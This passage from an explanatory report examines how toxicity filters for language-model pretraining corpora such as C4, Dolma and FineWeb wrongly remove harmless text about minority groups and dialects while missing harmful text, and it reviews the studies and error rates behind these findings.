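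The starting text also differed, since C4 had already been filtered with quality rules and Ai2's baseline had not. A classifier that happens to catch badly written text helps more when earlier filters haven't removed that text. Ai2 also tested its models differently, giving them multiple-choice questions without further training, while Longpre's team first trained its models on question answering.

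A developer also cannot reuse one classifier's threshold with another, because its effect depends on the classifier and on whether it scores sentences or documents. Perspective removed 39 per cent of C4 at a threshold of 0.3, while Ai2's classifiers removed at most 7.3 per cent of Dolma's web text at a similar threshold of 0.4.

Longpre and colleagues conclude that pretraining should aim to make models good at recognising toxic text, and that developers should curb toxic output later, for example through instruction tuning. They expect their findings to apply to Dolma and RedPajama because these corpora have largely the same ingredients. The case for keeping toxic text is reasonable if the developer will tune the model before anyone uses it, but weaker if the developer releases the pretrained model untuned. It also depends on how well tuning works on a model trained on more abusive text,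 which Longpre and colleagues did not test.

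## Checking what was wrongly removed and what was left in

A toxicity filter can delete harmless text and miss abusive text, and it is hard to tell from benchmark averages how often either happens. To find out, researchers have to read samples of the removed and kept text, or test models on the kinds of writing that filters tend to misjudge.

### Harmless text that filters remove

Toxicity classifiers are especially likely to cause the removal of harmless text that is about a minority group or written in its dialect. Developers train these classifiers on comments that people have labelled, and words like "gay" appear unusually often in the toxic examples. A classifier can then learn to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse. Classifiers also tend to give higher toxicity scores to text in African American English.

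These errors can carry over to a language model. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, scored the documents in C4 with Perspective, deleted those above a threshold, and trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on the rest. The table gives each model's loss. Like perplexity, loss measures how badly a model predicts text, but on a different scale, and lower is better.

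| Threshold | Documents kept | Loss on the least toxic documents | Loss on the most toxic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

All three thresholds are very strict. According to a figure the team cites, only 0.6 per cent of C4's documents score 0.5 or more, and Perspective's scores are meant as probabilities that a document is toxic. So by Perspective's estimate, almost everything the filters deleted was more likely harmless than toxic.

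After filtering, the models were worse at predicting toxic text, as expected, but also at predicting Wikipedia sentences about people. The unfiltered model did about equally well on sentences about male and female actors, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414, but filtering raised the loss more for the women. The loss rose most on sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted better than sentences about European Americans. Wikipedia biographies contain very little abuse, so the filter had probably removed a good deal of other harmless text about the same groups.

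Welbl and colleagues found a similar pattern for dialect. The unfiltered model already predicted tweets in African American English worse than tweets in White-aligned English (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap. They note that Albert Xu and colleagues reported a consistent result the same year.

Jesse Dodge and colleagues reported in 2021 that African American English accounts for only 0.07 per cent of C4's documents. The word list used to filter C4 may have contributed to this, but the figure alone is not enough to separate the list's effect from a shortage of such text in the original crawl.

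DeepMind's team also asked people to rate the models' continuations. After strong filtering, the raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored as very likely toxic to be harmless. After the strictest filter, 30.2 per cent of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Perspective also rated continuations of tweets in African American English as toxic more often than continuations of White-aligned tweets, while human raters found similar levels of toxicity in both.

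The damage would probably be smaller at the thresholds corpus builders use. Ai2's permissive setting removed only a small part of Dolma's web text, whereas DeepMind's strictest filter removed 78 per cent of C4's documents. But a classifier with the same biases would still make more mistakes on some people's writing than on others'.

### Dolma's dialect audit

Ai2 looked for this kind of bias in its classifiers. Soldaini and colleagues took unfiltered Reddit comments from subreddits devoted to particular countries, each with more than 50,000 comments, and measured the share that the classifier marked as toxic. At every threshold, the share differed by less than 5 per cent between any two places. They concluded there was "little to no bias".

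The result makes a very large difference between countries unlikely, but it is weak evidence about dialect. Soldaini and colleagues had to assume that most people in a country's subreddit live there and write in its variety of English. They call this a "crude proxy", and it cannot isolate a dialect used by a minority within one country. If one comment in twenty in an American subreddit were in African American English, and the classifier flagged 30 per cent of those comments but only 10 per cent of the rest, the overall rate would be 11 per cent. That is just one point higher than in a subreddit with no such comments, so the audit would miss the threefold bias.

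They also assumed that every subreddit contains about the same share of genuinely toxic comments. If that is wrong, the classifier can flag comments at the same rate in two subreddits but make more errors in one of them. For example, if 4 per cent of comments in one subreddit are abusive and 8 per cent in another, and the classifier flags 8 per cent in both, the audit would show no difference, although at least half of the flagged comments in the first subreddit would be harmless.

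Even a gap of less than 5 per cent may be large. If the figure means percentage points, rates of 3 and 7 per cent would meet that limit, though the second is more than twice the first.

Ai2 had better material for testing how its toxicity classifiers handle dialect. It had already checked its English-language filter on the International Corpus of English, which contains spoken and written English from nine countries, and found that the filter kept every document. It also had the tweets in African American English from its perplexity tests. Running the toxicity classifiers on those tweets would have tested their handling of that dialect directly, especially if people had first picked out the harmless tweets.

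### The side effects of an educational filter

A filter that doesn't target toxicity can still change how much of the same kinds of text remains in a corpus. One example is the filter for FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face's educational corpus. The team instructed Llama 3 to rate pages higher for coherent writing and relevance to school subjects, with no mention of insults, sex or dialect.

Penedo and colleagues measured the perplexity of two models, one trained on FineWeb and the other on FineWeb-Edu, on many kinds of text. The results selected here include a forum for "incels", men who often blame women for their lack of sexual relationships.

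| Text | FineWeb model | FineWeb-Edu model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incel forum | 18.3 | 20.8 | +14% |
| Reddit posts | 23.8 | 29.9 | +25% |
| General web pages | 14.5 | 18.3 | +26% |
| Wikipedia on the arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 | +39% |
| White-aligned tweets | 98.5 | 192.4 | +95% |
| Tweets in African American English | 246.9 | 575.1 | +133% |
| Wikipedia on public health | 12.8 | 11.8 | −8% |
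| Scientific papers | 12.2 | 10.2 | −16% |

The educational filter seems to have moved the corpus away from informal writing and entertainment as a whole, rather than removing misogyny in particular. The model's predictions worsened on the incel forum, but they worsened more on general web pages. A separate comparison of topics supports this explanation. FineWeb-Edu has much more text about education, history and politics than FineWeb, and less about film, travel and business.

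The results for tweets are more worrying, although much of the increase in perplexity on African American English reflects a general loss of tweet-like text, since perplexity nearly doubled even on White-aligned tweets. The gap between the dialects still grew. Perplexity on African American English was 2.5 times that on White-aligned English for the FineWeb model, and 3 times for the FineWeb-Edu model.

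These scores do not measure how much text in each dialect the filter deleted. They also do not show that the FineWeb-Edu model writes less abuse, or that it gives worse answers to people who use African American English. But they are a good reason for a developer to test for such problems before training on educational text alone.

### Harmful text that remains

In FineWeb's data sheet, Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that "a significant number of documents" that passed the blocklist could be considered toxic or harmful, but they do not estimate how many. In a sample of about 10 billion tokens, they found that names of religions often appeared alongside dating terms, as in "jewish singles". This suggests that a fair number of pages from dating sites, or advertisements for them, survived the filters.

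Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, provide an estimate. The team, at Microsoft, took a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb and had GPT-4 Omni, an OpenAI model, sort them into three groups:

- **Toxic** pages promote harm, such as racist propaganda or instructions for fraud.
- **Topical** pages discuss a harmful subject without promoting it, such as a news report on a riot or a clinic's advice on eating disorders.
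- **Safe** pages have nothing to do with the harms on the team's list.

Between 2.1 and 4.1 per cent of the pages were toxic, and between 3.4 and 10.6 per cent were topical. If toxic pages are of average length, 2.1 per cent of a corpus of FineWeb's size would be about 315 billion tokens, which is more text than all of C4. However, the definition of toxic is broader than the one behind Dolma's classifiers, because it includes conspiracy theories, illegal activity and the promotion of self-harm.

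The estimate for topical pages also matters for over-removal, because a filter that cannot tell a page about suicide prevention from one that encourages suicide may well delete more useful pages than harmful ones.

GPT-4 Omni made mistakes too. Mendu and colleagues checked its labels against those of two experts on 491 pages.

| Kind of harm | Flagged pages that were toxic | Toxic pages that it flagged |
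|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 89% | 87% |
| Illegal activity | 77% | 77% |
| Conspiracy theories and other ideological harm | 80% | 57% |
| Hate and violence | 73% | 61% |
| Self-harm | 59% | 83% |
| All toxic pages | 87% | 79% |

Some of these figures rest on very few examples, such as the 12 toxic pages about self-harm. The team also chose the test pages to include many difficult cases, so error rates on ordinary web pages may differ. Still, sexual content was clearly easier to identify than hate. Many of the errors on hate involved news reports that repeated hateful statements without endorsing them.

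Mendu and colleagues then used GPT-4 Omni's labels to train a much smaller classifier that would be practical to run on a large corpus. It found 88 per cent of the pages that GPT-4 Omni had labelled as toxic for sexual content, but only 44 per cent of those labelled as toxic for hate and violence, so a developer who relied on it would keep more than half of those pages.

A sample of a million pages gives a reasonable estimate of how common harmful text is, but it can miss a rare cluster of extreme pages. In *Going over FineWeb with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) therefore made whole collections searchable. They indexed four languages from a version of FineWeb2 that SwissAI, a Swiss language-model project, had filtered further, and searched them for slurs and insults from the Weaponized Words dictionary.

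| Language | Size of the text | Terms searched | Average matches per term |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 634 GB | 53 | 7,590 |
| French | 515 GB | 75 | 7,607 |
| Italian | 329 GB | 24 | 5,887 |
| Swiss German | 0.1 GB | 53 | 21 |

These numbers may be too low for common terms. Elasticsearch, the search software the team used, stops counting at 10,000 matches by default, and none of the averages exceeds that limit.

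Many of the matches are harmless, so the numbers also do not measure toxicity. For the German insult "halt die Fresse" (roughly "shut your trap"), the top results include a novelty mug, a translation page and a joke encyclopedia. Another result comes from a site that neither Hugging Face's blocklist nor SwissAI's extra filtering had removed, although its address is obviously pornographic.

Altemir Marinas and colleagues ran similar searches on part of a less strictly filtered version of FineWeb-Edu, an English dataset. A search for "transtrender", an insult aimed at transgender people, returned an essay asking readers to stop using the word, an incel wiki and an investment company called Transtrend. A search for "vaccines cause autism" returned pages that promote the claim as well as pages that debunk it, so the filter for educational text had let some misinformation through.

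Soldaini and colleagues used an analysis tool called WIMBD ("What's In My Big Data?") to count the websites, dates and languages in Dolma. The largest sources by number of tokens are Google Patents and the websites of the scientific publishers Nature and Frontiers. Soldaini and colleagues do not estimate how much toxic text remains in Dolma. Users of RedPajama-V2 can roughly count the toxic text in that corpus with the labels supplied.

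### Checks that a corpus user can run

The most useful check is to have people read and label random samples of removed and kept text without knowing which is which. Their labels show how much harmless text the filter deletes and how much harmful text it misses. If 2 per cent of kept pages are toxic, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 of them, which is enough to put the true rate between roughly 1 and 3 per cent. Extra pages that scored close to the threshold are also worth reading, since a small change to the threshold would affect those first.

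Finding text that a filter wrongly flagged is easiest with RedPajama-V2, which keeps the flagged pages in the dataset. Users of FineWeb and Dolma would first have to recover the removed text.

The overall error rate can be low even when the rate for one group is high, so users should also compare error rates across dialects and topics. To avoid the weaknesses of Dolma's audit, they can collect texts that people have judged harmless, in several dialects, and measure how often the filter flags texts in each dialect. The same test works for topics such as contraception, gay rights and news reports about hate crimes.

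Finally, users should record the tool, the unit of text it scores and the threshold. Soldaini and colleagues criticise Google for omitting the unit and threshold from its account of PaLM 2, although their own paper is inconsistent about the unit. If the tool is a language model, users should also record the exact model and the prompt. Using Mendu and colleagues' prompt, GPT-4 Omni found 79 per cent of toxic pages, Gemini 2 Flash found 55 per cent and a version of DeepSeek R1 found 3 per cent.

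The same tool and threshold can produce very different results. Welbl and colleagues cite a figure of 0.6 per cent for the share of C4's documents that Perspective scored at 0.5 or more, but Longpre and colleagues' filter removed 24 per cent of C4 at that threshold. Longpre's team had restored the pages that C4's word list excludes, but these were too few to explain the whole difference. The way each team scored long documents may explain some of the rest. Mendu and colleagues, for example, split each page into 500-character pieces and used the highest score, which gives a long page many more chances to cross the threshold.
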